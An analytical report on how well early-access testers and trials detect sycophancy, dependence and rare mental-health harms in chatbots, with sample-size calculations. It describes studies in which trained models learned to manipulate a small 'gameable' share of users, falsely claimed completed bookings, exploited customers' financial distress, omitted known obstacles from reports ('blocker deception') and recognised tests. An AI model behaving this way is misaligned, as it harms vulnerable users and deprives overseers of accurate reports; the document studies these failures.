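| Sadness at parting | Little rise before the last week | Sharper rise in week four | Kirk and colleagues |
| Loneliness after giving up AI | Lower during the two weeks | Still lower two weeks later | Zhao and colleagues |
| Feeling competent and in control after giving up AI | No significant change by day 14 | Higher two weeks later | Zhao and colleagues |

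Ratings and mood favoured the warm model from the start, when its advantage was largest. People's views of the AI changed within a week. Signs of attachment took longer to appear or appeared only when the trial ended. Satisfaction with real relationships fell over three weeks, but no one has shown that the drop takes that long.

A test of whether a model fosters dependence should therefore probably last at least four weeks, end with testers losing access to the model, and include another survey two weeks later. Eight weeks would be better, because the warm versions were still ahead after four. Even an eight-week test would reveal little about effects that take a year to develop.

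Length alone would not be enough. Sadness at parting rose even with the cold versions, so a developer would need to give some people a different model for comparison. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, the number of people in each group must be about

n = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

A trial would need 392 people with the new model and 392 with the old one to detect the effect on social satisfaction (d = 0.20), and 1,568 in each group to detect an effect half as large. Surveying the same people repeatedly would reduce these numbers somewhat, and dropouts would raise them.

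Many companies could recruit that many people, but finding the time is harder. If OpenAI had begun a four-week trial of GG on its release day, the trial would have ended on 24 April 2025, the day the company began rolling out HH.

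## Harms that reach only a few users

A trial with 400 people in each group can detect a small drop in average satisfaction with friends. It would probably miss a model that encourages one person's delusions and leaves the other 399 unharmed, because one person hardly changes an average. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The reporters surely missed others, but even several thousand would be a tiny share of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

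### The chance of including an affected person

If a problem affects a proportion p of users, the chance that a random cohort of n people includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each tester has a probability p of being affected, the chance that none of n testers is affected is (1 − p)ⁿ. A company needs about 3/p testers for a 95 percent chance of including at least one who is affected.

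OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rough values for p. The company estimated that in a given week about 0.15 percent of active users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The last three rows of the table use invented assumptions about who volunteers and what they report.

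| | Heightened attachment (0.15%) | Possible psychosis or mania (0.07%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 100 testers include a case | 14% | 7% |
| Chance that 1,000 testers include a case | 78% | 50% |
| Testers needed for a 95% chance | 2,000 | 4,300 |
| The same, if affected people volunteer half as often | 4,000 | 8,600 |
| The same, if only one case in ten is reported | 20,000 | 43,000 |
| The same, if both are true | 40,000 | 86,000 |

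OpenAI's percentages measure how often users show signs of conditions such as mania, not how often ChatGPT caused harm. A person in a manic episode may show signs of it to any chatbot, even one that responds perfectly. OpenAI also made these estimates after it released GPT-5, so the rates may have been different when the more flattering versions of GPT-4o were the default.

OpenAI warned that its figures could change materially as its methods improved, and that detecting something so rare means accepting some false alarms. Suppose 7 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis, and the system catches 6 of them but also flags one in a thousand of the other users. It then flags 16 people, 10 of them wrongly.

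Self-selection could make a cohort less likely to include people with psychosis, since someone in an acute crisis is probably less likely than others to apply for early access. But it could also bring in more people who are attached to ChatGPT, who may be more likely to apply because they care a great deal about what the next model will be like. If they volunteered twice as often as everyone else, about 1,000 testers would be enough for a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

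Reporting is a bigger obstacle. Like the delighted users who emailed Sam Altman in March 2025, a tester who believes that a model has revealed his cosmic mission will not report it as a problem. OpenAI got its estimates by analysing conversations rather than relying on complaints. A company could do the same with its testers' conversations, and would then not need a cohort ten times as large.

People who might be susceptible are much more common than people who show signs in any one week. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking were among the most vulnerable to constant validation, and that studies put this group at 5 to 15 percent of the population. Even at 5 percent, a random cohort of 100 would almost certainly include at least one such person. But most of them would get through a short test without trouble, so the company would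 learn little from including them.

It would also be hard to recruit the right people on purpose, even leaving aside the ethics. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61 percent of the "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. A company seeking volunteers with a history of psychosis would have missed these patients before they became ill.

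### Why one case is not enough

A company that gives a new model to 4,300 people should expect three of them to show signs of psychosis even if the model makes no difference. To find out whether the new model makes things worse, the company has to compare these testers with people using the old one.

Let p₁ be the rate with the old model and p₂ the rate with the new one. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 percent two-sided test, the number of people in each group must be about

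n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If the new model doubles the rate from 0.07 to 0.14 percent, each group needs about 34,000 people. The company would then expect 24 cases with the old model and 48 with the new one. With 4,300 people in each group, it would expect three cases and six. In about one in five trials of that size, the new model would produce no more cases than the old one.

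A volunteer programme with a few thousand members therefore can't detect a doubling, however perceptive the members are. It could detect a tenfold rise, which would need only about 1,500 people in each group. An A/B test could easily be large enough to detect a doubling, because 68,000 people are less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users. But this works only if the company looks for signs of distress, which OpenAI was not yet doing when it tested HH.

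One case can be enough to show a fault if it is plain from the model's own words. An engineer who reads a transcript in which the model congratulates someone on stopping their medication can tell from that alone that the response was bad. The engineer would need 34,000 more people only to find out whether the new model leaves more people unwell than the old one did.

A harmful response may look fine to a reader who knows nothing about the user. A diet plan that suits most people could be dangerous for someone recovering from an eating disorder, but an engineer who sees only the plan would have no reason to object. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) compared safety scores from evaluators who had detailed information about a user with scores from evaluators who had none. The uninformed evaluators rated responses as safer, particularly when the user was highly vulnerable. Adding details that users might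 realistically mention in their prompts did not close the gap.

### A model that singles people out

These calculations assume that the model treats all users alike and that some happen to react badly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can instead learn which users to manipulate.

The researchers began with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training. In one of their four settings, called therapy-talk, simulated users told the model about problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Another AI model judged how satisfied each user would be with the response. The researchers treated the highest-rated conversations as thumbs-up clicks and the lowest-rated ones as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the process until satisfaction stopped rising.

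When every simulated user rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use, theft and violence. In a more realistic version, the researchers divided the users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave positive feedback to harmful encouragement, and the model received background information implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users preferred sensible advice, and their background information implied that they were independent.

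Even when only 2 percent of users could be gamed, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful impulses while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The results held when the researchers distinguished these users by other differences in background instead of telling the model they were gullible.

Invented ratings can illustrate why training on feedback leads to this. If independent users rate sensible advice 7 out of 10 and the gameable 2 percent rate it 4, the average is 6.94. If the model encourages everyone, the gameable users might give it 9 and the rest 3, and the average falls to 3.12. If it encourages only the gameable users and still gives the rest sensible advice, the average rises from 6.94 to 7.04. Training favours this last policy, and anyone watching the average would see a slight improvement.

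Recruiting more testers does not solve this problem. A random cohort of 200 has a 98 percent chance of including at least one member of a 2 percent minority, but that person likes the model's behavior and rates it highly. The other testers, however many there are, can't report the manipulation because they never encounter it.

A complaint from someone other than the tester might not help either. If a tester's sister sends the company a screenshot of the model encouraging him to drink, an engineer will probably ask the model the same question. Unless the engineer also gives the model what it had learned about him, it will recommend talking to a doctor, and the reply in the screenshot will look like a fluke.

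Standard tests failed in the same way. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the models trained by Williams and colleagues scored no differently on existing sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks than they had before training. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to three quarters of the training total, improved the benchmark scores but hardly reduced the harm in therapy-talk. A benchmark that gave the model the same cues about its users would probably have exposed the behaviour, but its designers would have to guess which cues mattered.

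Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though it could backfire. When users asked the chatbot to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, the model trained without the filter learned to claim falsely that it had made the booking. The model trained with the filter learned to talk users out of the trip instead. This is harder for users to notice, because they will eventually discover that they have no ticket but may never suspect that the chatbot manipulated them into changing their plans.

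### How far the simulation can be trusted

The main weakness of these experiments is that no real person gave feedback. The researchers told an AI model to judge responses as a gullible user would, and the clues to each user's character were much clearer than in ordinary conversation. Real people who want encouragement to drink may also resent getting it. Williams and colleagues acknowledged that one of their other settings was unrealistic, and they tested small minorities of gameable users only in therapy-talk. They argued that the result matters as long as a few real users reward harmful responses, and noted that repeating the experiment on such people would be costly and ethically difficult.

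Companies also don't usually train a model on users' clicks alone. OpenAI combined them with other rewards when it made HH. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), about the development of chatbots already in public use, concluded that signals such as predicted thumbs-up clicks were unsuitable to use directly in reinforcement learning. One reason was that users typically clicked at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries were common. The developers still used the signals to help rank candidate responses. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) went further and trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's AI assistant would react with "Love". Users tended to give that reaction to encouraging and positive responses. The incentive that Williams and colleagues simulated therefore exists in real products, but this does not show that any of them learned to single people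 out.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens later found that the result depends heavily on the details. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), they adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 models, the largest about 28 times the size of the smallest. One trained model told a validation-seeking user who was thinking of smoking to stay thin, "I think you'd be a fool not to try". When an exhausted new parent asked how to manage stress without smoking, the same model suggested seeing a doctor.

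In therapy-talk, larger models were much less likely to single out gameable users, with a correlation of −0.84 between a model's size and the extra harm it did to them. But the correlation was +0.81 when users asked a general-purpose chatbot whether to try something harmful for the first time, and +0.72 for political flattery. The researchers traced the reversal partly to whether the instructions cast the model as a therapist, and partly to whether it had to infer a user's weakness from their writing. A company therefore can't assume that a bigger model will be less likely to single out gameable users.

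The training method also mattered. Williams and colleagues trained on the best- and worst-rated conversations from a large pool, so even a rare harmful response could influence the model if a user rated it highly. Eshuijs and colleagues compared several responses to the same prompt, which mostly reinforced responses the model was already likely to give, and the model's earlier safety training provided some protection. However, half of their users were gameable, so they did not test whether a model would still learn to identify gameable users when they made up only 2 percent of the total.

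Current models can also exploit vulnerable people without learning to do so from feedback. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as a company's chat assistant, with a hidden instruction to promote whichever of two options the model would not normally recommend. In one case, an airline customer who was very short of money asked a model whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times without the hidden instruction, but when given the instruction, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

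Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or financial trouble against them. To check whether this vulnerability mattered, the researchers compared customers who said money was tight with otherwise identical customers who said it was not an issue. Among nine openly available models, the hidden goal raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who were short of money than for those who were not, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. Having nobody to talk to made no difference. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol hardly ever pushed the hidden goal.

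The experiment shows that many of these models can use a single sentence about someone's troubles to decide how to persuade that person. It does not confirm that feedback teaches them to manipulate, because they were following instructions. An early-access tester who talks to such a model without the airline's instructions will get honest advice about the refund.

### Risky conversations that users liked

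In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and elsewhere, analysed 1.5 million conversations that real users had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could "disempower" users in one of three ways. The AI could distort users' beliefs about reality, users could let it make moral judgments for them, or they could let it make their personal decisions and write their personal messages.

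One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. Ordinary sycophancy might be rated a mild distortion of reality, and confirming a delusion about a government plot a severe one. Anthropic published the resulting approximate rates.

| Potential harm | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
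| Moral judgments handed over | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Personal decisions handed over | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates are per conversation, so they are not comparable with OpenAI's per-user rates. The cases are also spread unevenly across topics. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with under 1 percent of those about software, which made up around 40 percent of all use. If severe cases were spread evenly, about 3,900 conversations would give a 95 percent chance of including one with severely distorted beliefs, and a cohort of 200 people could produce that many in a few weeks. But a cohort of programmers could have tens of thousands of conversations and encounter very few severe cases.

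The ratings measure only what could happen to a user. The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the chatbot.

The accuracy of the automated ratings is also uncertain. More than 95 percent fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and a system that rated everything "mild" would meet that standard for three of the four. The initial filter missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

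Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern was much the same across topics, so more generous ratings of conversations about relationships do not alone explain it. The study could not show whether the same users would have preferred a more careful response.

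The people who rated these conversations chose to do so, which makes them a little like volunteer testers. Risky conversations became more common in the rated sample during 2025, but the researchers could not tell how much Claude or its users had changed, or whether different people had started rating conversations.

Users were usually willing participants. They asked Claude whether they were in the right or what to write to a partner, and seldom objected to the answer. Anthropic concluded that people were voluntarily giving up their judgment and that Claude was going along with it. A tester told to look for manipulation might find none, because the model was doing what the tester asked.

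Automated judgment did not reliably correct for users' tastes either. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering response, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose among several responses to each. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, but the model's choices did not make disempowering responses much more or less common.

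Users' opinions changed when they regretted what they had done. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote for them, and later told Claude things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Conversations with signs that someone had acted against their own values received fewer thumbs-up clicks than average. If Marek sends his business partner a letter that the model wrote, he may approve of it on Monday but regret sending it by Friday, so a developer that asks for his opinion only on Monday would record him as satisfied.

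Asking testers again later would work less well for false beliefs. Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a distorted view of reality still received more thumbs-up clicks than average. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted people they believed were conspiring against them, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. A tester in that position might well still give the company positive feedback.

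## What early testers noticed in GPT-5 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Some people who get models early judge them for a living, or close to it, unlike the Claude users who casually clicked thumbs-up after a risky conversation. OpenAI gives new models to selected developers, academics and newsletter writers days or weeks before the public, and many of them publish a review within hours of the release. If early testers are easily pleased, their reviews should be kinder than the public's reaction. Their reviews of GPT-5 were kinder in August 2025, but when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, some of the harshest reviews came from people with early access.

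### The first reviews of GPT-5

A few weeks before releasing GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, OpenAI invited five developers to its headquarters to try the model in front of a film crew. Simon Willison, one of the five, disclosed that OpenAI paid them for the session. After the session, he used GPT-5 as his main model for about two weeks. The others included Theo Browne, who makes videos about programming, and Ben Hylak, who runs a software start-up.

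Willison and Hylak published reviews on release day, Hylak in the newsletter Latent Space. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about using AI, also had early access and published a review that day.

| | Coding | Reasoning and general use | Tone | Attachment to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willison | Competent | Rarely made mistakes, though no dramatic advance | Described OpenAI's training against sycophancy | Not discussed |
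| Hylak | Solved a problem that had defeated rival models | The closest model yet to human-level general AI | Worse at writing than GPT-4.5, and perhaps than GPT-4o | Not discussed |
| Mollick | Built a program for designing buildings from vague requests | Worked out for itself what to do next | Hardly discussed | Not discussed |

All three reviews were favourable, and none of the reviewers predicted that people would miss GPT-4o. Hylak came closest when he suggested that the older model might be the better writer, but he was comparing the quality of their prose. Three reviews are a small sample, and a less prominent tester may have predicted it.

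### The loss of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Users complained on Reddit that the new model was curt and cold, and some wrote as though a friend had died. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. He later wrote that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier technologies, and that suddenly removing models they depended on had been a mistake. About a week after the release, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer by adding small touches like "Good question". The company said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

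The day after the release, Willison described the removal of GPT-4o as a surprise. Early testers could hardly have predicted the reaction to a decision they did not know about. They also had GPT-4o throughout, so unlike the participants in the month-long British trial, they never faced losing the chatbot they were used to. OpenAI gave GPT-5 to programmers, but to predict the protests it would have had to take GPT-4o away from people who had been confiding in it for months.

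This makes the episode weak evidence about whether early testers can detect flattery. The trait that caused the trouble belonged to the old model, and GPT-5 flattered users less. A reviewer who noticed that GPT-5 gave fewer compliments would probably have welcomed the change, since many people had wanted one since the April rollback. The reviewers failed to predict how strangers who used ChatGPT very differently would feel about the change.

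Browne did change his mind about GPT-5, but for a different reason. He praised the model at its launch but reportedly withdrew the praise within weeks because the released version wrote worse code for him than the one he had tested. It is unclear what had changed. OpenAI acknowledged that the system for choosing between GPT-5's faster and slower models had failed for part of release day, which made GPT-5 seem less capable than it was. Browne may also have been too impressed at first, since he had tried the model for only a couple of hours with a film crew present, which are poor conditions for finding faults.

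### The reviews of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI described Astra as a model for "your hardest projects" that achieved better results with less output. Tests on fixed tasks supported this. Astra scored 62 on a combined index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, second to Claude Fable 5.2 with 65. It cost $4 per task, compared with $26.54 for Fable.

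Those figures come from the Chinese technology site 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), which contrasts them with what early testers wrote. Matt Shumer, the former chief executive of the AI writing company HyperWrite, had tested Astra before its release. Eight minutes after the release, he posted that it was basically unusable and that he did not recommend it. Mollick, usually a patient reviewer, found it very unstable and odd. He called it OpenAI's first frontier release since GPT-4.5 without a clear improvement.

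Browne went further and called it the worst model release in OpenAI's history, according to 新智元's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026). Dan Shipper, who runs the newsletter company Every, was also harsh, but the technology analyst Max Weinbach was more favourable.

In *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, Keverenge (2026) reports that reviewers repeatedly saw the models get stuck in unproductive loops, give up on assignments too early and write summaries that were needlessly hard to understand. Browne's main test was a project to rewrite the programming language TypeScript in another language, Rust. He had already spent more than $300,000 on AI for it. Astra worked on it for seven days without making progress, and Keverenge reports that one project performed worse after days of attempted improvements.

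Browne needed days to find out that Astra would not finish a large job, and a shorter trial might have given him a much better impression. He conceded that Astra was excellent at reviewing code, found problems that other models missed, and sometimes came up with really original solutions. He also thought it was world-class at 3D graphics and games, and extraordinarily good at operating a computer. A tester who spent an afternoon making a 3D game with it could have written an enthusiastic and accurate review.

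### Whether the reviewers were simply hard to please

Early testers don't seem to dislike every new model, since they had mostly praised the previous one, GPT-6 Astra, two months earlier. Latent Space used more than 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that AI companies charge for) on practical tasks and judged GPT-6 Astra to be one of a new class of fully capable AI engineers. In Lenny's Newsletter's *GPT-6 Astra is a banger*, a reviewer with early access described it completing several projects on which earlier models had repeatedly failed.

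Every's review, *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable*, was more mixed. Shipper was enthusiastic about how GPT-6 Astra operated software, but the reviewers found that Claude Fable 5.1 still did better on complicated apps and that Astra added text and buttons nobody had asked for.

Shipper spoke well of one model in September and criticised its successor in November. Mollick praised GPT-5 and criticised GPT-6.2 Astra. So neither reviewer likes or dislikes every new model. Their standards may have risen in between, as those of regular Chatbot Arena voters did, but two months is a short time for that to explain such a large change.

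The public seems to have reacted similarly. Ten days after the release, Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that feedback had been mostly negative, although some people liked the model. He thought Astra could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted. His summary draws on posts by people who follow AI closely and may well have read Browne's review before forming their own opinions, so it is only partly independent confirmation.

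News coverage also exaggerates how negative the early testers were. An article about a prominent developer who hates OpenAI's new model will attract more readers than one about a developer who finds it quite useful. OpenAI has not published a list of early testers, so no one outside the company can calculate what share were disappointed.

### Obstacles left out of the final response

The early testers complained that Astra's reports were hard to read. OpenAI had measured a related fault that is harder to notice. Suppose a developer asks a model to fix a payment page and run the tests. The model changes the code but can't run the tests because it lacks the password for the test system. Its final response describes the fix in detail but doesn't mention that the tests never ran. Everything in the response can be true, but the developer now believes that the page works.

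OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra omitted a known obstacle from its final response in 22.28 percent of coding tasks, compared with 11.09 percent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI calls this "blocker deception". These rates may not apply to everyday work, where many tasks run into no serious obstacle.

If a tester's tasks were like OpenAI's, he would have a 92 percent chance of receiving at least one such response in ten tasks with the new model. The chance would have been 69 percent with the older model, so he could not conclude from one such response that the new model was worse. A company would need about 170 tasks with each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, according to the formula for comparing two rates. Seventeen testers could complete that many if each ran ten tasks on each model, but they would have to check every result.

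Of the faults in GPT-6.2 Astra, leaving out bad news is the most like flattery, because it makes a response more pleasant to read. It is also the fault that the published reviews give the least evidence of testers noticing. Testers can see that a model keeps repeating the same steps or that a summary makes no sense, but they would have to check the work to find an omission, because a report that leaves out bad news looks like a report on a job that went well. Browne discovered that his project had made no progress because he could measure the code's performance.

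Flattery and blocker deception may also have similar causes. Mowshowitz observed that Astra seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. If the grader used in training reads only the final response, a model could score better by leaving out an obstacle, much as it could earn a thumbs-up from a user with a compliment. OpenAI has not confirmed that this happened with Astra, so it remains a guess.

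Other tests gave little sign of the problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's summary that both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but were more likely to omit known obstacles. On the alignment part of another benchmark, GDPx, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6 percent, four times the previous best. Much of that gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which it asked for permission before acting and kept personal data private. Evidently, a model can become less open about what went wrong even as it takes more care to ask permission.

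OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor did. A model that recognises an artificial test may behave better in it than elsewhere, which is a good reason to have early testers. Browne's half-finished programming project is ordinary work, so it probably looks much less like a test.

The offline evaluation, though, did better on this fault than the published reviews. OpenAI knew what to look for and could compare the model's report with what the model had encountered. Testers with the full record of a model's work could make the same comparison, but few would read through several hours of it after getting a report that everything was fine.

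### The decision to release

OpenAI released Astra despite having measured this fault, and it appears to have known about at least some of the others. Altman wrote in his announcement that the company had more work to do on "making the models nice to work with" and would prioritize this in upcoming releases.

Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied to the critics that the company had made substantial changes in the last three or four days before launch, and he believed some reviewers had missed them. This is plausible, because Browne published his verdict on release day, so his seven-day test must have begun before those changes. Like the volunteers in Google's Search Labs, some reviewers may have judged a model that the public never used.

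The changes cannot have solved everything, since the people whose feedback Mowshowitz collected after the release were mostly unhappy too. They also make a longer trial difficult. A month-long test will mostly measure earlier versions if the company keeps changing the model until the week of its release, but freezing the model for that month would prevent the company from fixing the faults that testers report.

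新智元 also cites several unnamed sources who said OpenAI's own engineers had stopped using Astra in their daily work and switched to a faster version of Sol. If so, the engineers may have largely agreed with the outside testers, or they may have preferred Sol only for its speed. Unnamed sources are also weak evidence that the switch happened.

Releasing Astra was not necessarily wrong. It was strong at many things, cost less to use than its predecessor, and had faults that users would soon discover. A programmer who finds Astra exasperating can switch to another model the same day. But the users worst affected by a flattering model may be the last to leave it, so a company has less excuse for releasing one and letting customers decide.

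### What reviewers stand to gain

The early reviews of GPT-6.2 Astra disprove the general claim that people with early access are easily pleased. The reviewers were less lenient than the players who recommended unfinished games on Steam. But most were professionals OpenAI had invited, and they have different things to gain or lose from criticising a model than volunteers do.

Reviewers have a reason to be gentle because they need continued early access. The company decides who gets the model early, and a newsletter that publishes its review on release day gets far more attention than one that starts testing that morning. Being paid to appear in a launch video could have a similar effect, though Willison disclosed his payment, which at least let readers take it into account.

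Criticism does not always end a reviewer's access. Browne reportedly withdrew his praise for GPT-5, and fifteen months later he was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. His large following may protect him, because OpenAI benefits from his coverage and people would notice if he lost access. An unknown volunteer lacks that protection, but a volunteer's complaint is usually private, so the company has less reason to punish it.

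Strong opinions such as "banger" and "worst release ever" get more attention than a careful list of strengths and weaknesses, and a verdict posted eight minutes after a launch will get more attention than one posted the following week. This could make testers' public reviews harsher than their private opinions as easily as it could make them kinder. A company that wants to know what its testers think should therefore also read their private feedback, which isn't written for an audience.

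Reputation is probably the best protection against undeserved praise. If Browne recommends a model for programming, thousands of developers will try it within a day, and those who waste a week on it will remember who recommended it. That gives him good reason to test a model on a large project before praising it, and his experience with GPT-5 gave him even more.

Browne faces little such pressure to report flattery. Developers who follow him want to know whether a model can finish a job, and few would blame him for not mentioning that it was too kind about their business plans. Many would not have noticed the flattery themselves. It is also embarrassing for a reviewer to admit that a model convinced him for seven days that he was a genius, while reporting that it wasted seven days of his time on a failed project makes him look thorough.

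## OpenAI's opt-in alpha phase and the alternatives

OpenAI chose Browne and the other reviewers to get early access to GPT-6.2 Astra. After withdrawing HH in 2025, the company had proposed a test that people could sign up for, along with changes to how it decides on a release. It has made some of those changes but has apparently not introduced the volunteer test.

### What OpenAI promised

On 2 May 2025 OpenAI wrote that it planned to introduce an opt-in alpha phase "in some cases", so that interested users could give direct feedback before launch. It did not firmly commit to holding one, and it did not specify which cases it meant, how long the phase would last or what it would ask the volunteers.

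OpenAI's other promises were firmer. It would formally consider behaviour problems, such as deception, hallucination and personality, as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests looked good. It would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision, and it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

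If OpenAI had followed these rules in April, the Model Behavior team's sense that HH was off could have stopped the release without any volunteer testers.

### What became of the promises

There appears to be no public record that the alpha phase took place, though OpenAI has run other kinds of early access. TestingCatalog's *ChatGPT Alpha* describes an earlier "Join alpha" banner that let users try ChatGPT's menus in other languages. In December 2024, before it promised the alpha phase, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models in *Early access for safety testing*.

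More recent previews went to organisations. OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* describes a preview limited to trusted partners whose participation the company had shared with the US government. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model went first to a limited number of organisations and reached paying ChatGPT users over the following days. A company given early access to test a model on its software is unlikely to ask it about a family quarrel. OpenAI may also have run a small alpha phase without announcing it.

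OpenAI introduced sycophancy evaluations, which it reported in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It gave models a fixed set of messages resembling real use and scored how sycophantic the responses were. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI also checked a random sample of responses from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69 percent less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users. These evaluations corrected a serious fault in the test of HH, which had measured whether people liked the model but not whether it flattered them.

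It is unclear whether OpenAI still does this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults that August, lists no sycophancy evaluation in its contents. The safety, health and alignment sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) don't report one. Both cards cover emotional reliance. OpenAI had created a new set of tests for it by October 2025, according to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

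OpenAI may measure sycophancy privately or measure parts of it under other names. Edwards (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* that the company's test for political bias checks whether ChatGPT amplifies a user's emotional political language. But without a published sycophancy score, outsiders can't tell whether a new default model flatters people more than the last one.

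The promise to block releases is harder to judge, because a model that OpenAI blocked might never become public. In August 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol even though its tests conflicted. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9 percent of the model's messages broke OpenAI's policies, compared with 3.3 percent for the model it replaced. OpenAI said that tests on live users had shown no increase in undesirable responses and that it would investigate the disparity.

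That is a better reason than OpenAI had in April 2025, since these live tests checked for bad responses as well as user satisfaction. The simulations were also deliberately difficult, so the 9.9 percent figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. Still, OpenAI had again given a favourable live test more weight than an unfavourable warning. Conversations about self-harm are rare, and a small live test could easily include too few of them to reveal an increase. Three months later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though its rate of omitting known obstacles had doubled. OpenAI had committed to blocking releases over a list of problems that included deception, even when other results looked good. But it had not said how serious a problem would have to be, so outsiders can't tell whether it broke that commitment.

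Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether hands-on testing now counts for more.

### Complaints about later updates

Later versions of ChatGPT also drew complaints of flattery, though far fewer than HH did. OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025 and reported no rise in sycophancy, but a user on the company's developer forum complained in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* that "Great question!" was appearing in responses. Both could be right, because a model can open with a compliment and then disagree, and a test for undue agreement might not count the compliment.

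TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported that some users found ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, but that its reporter's five tests "told a different story". Five tests could easily miss flattery. If a model flattered people in 9 percent of conversations, someone who tried five would have a 62 percent chance of seeing no flattery.

OpenAI has kept adjusting ChatGPT's manner. In February 2026, it made GPT-5.2 Instant "more measured and grounded in tone". In March, it removed unnecessary caveats and overconfident phrasing in response to users' feedback. It conceded in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that such problems "don't always show up in benchmarks". In December, Keverenge reported in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (2026) that people had complained that the chatbot no longer used their names unless they asked. OpenAI admitted it had overcorrected after instructing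 an earlier model to use names less often.

In all of these cases, the complaints came from people using the released product. Early testers may have noticed some of the same problems, but no published account credits them with doing so.

### How an alpha phase would do on the five conditions

Volunteers would probably encounter flattery more often than most people because they use chatbots heavily. Enthusiasts exposed Bing's hostility by talking to it for hours. But many volunteers would spend the test using the model for programming, and a short alpha phase would miss effects that take a month to appear.

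Volunteers would also have some advantage in recognising flattery. Regular users of the old model can tell when the new one gushes, as many did with HH. A gradual change or calm agreement would be harder to spot, and OpenAI's proposal did not mention telling volunteers what to look for.

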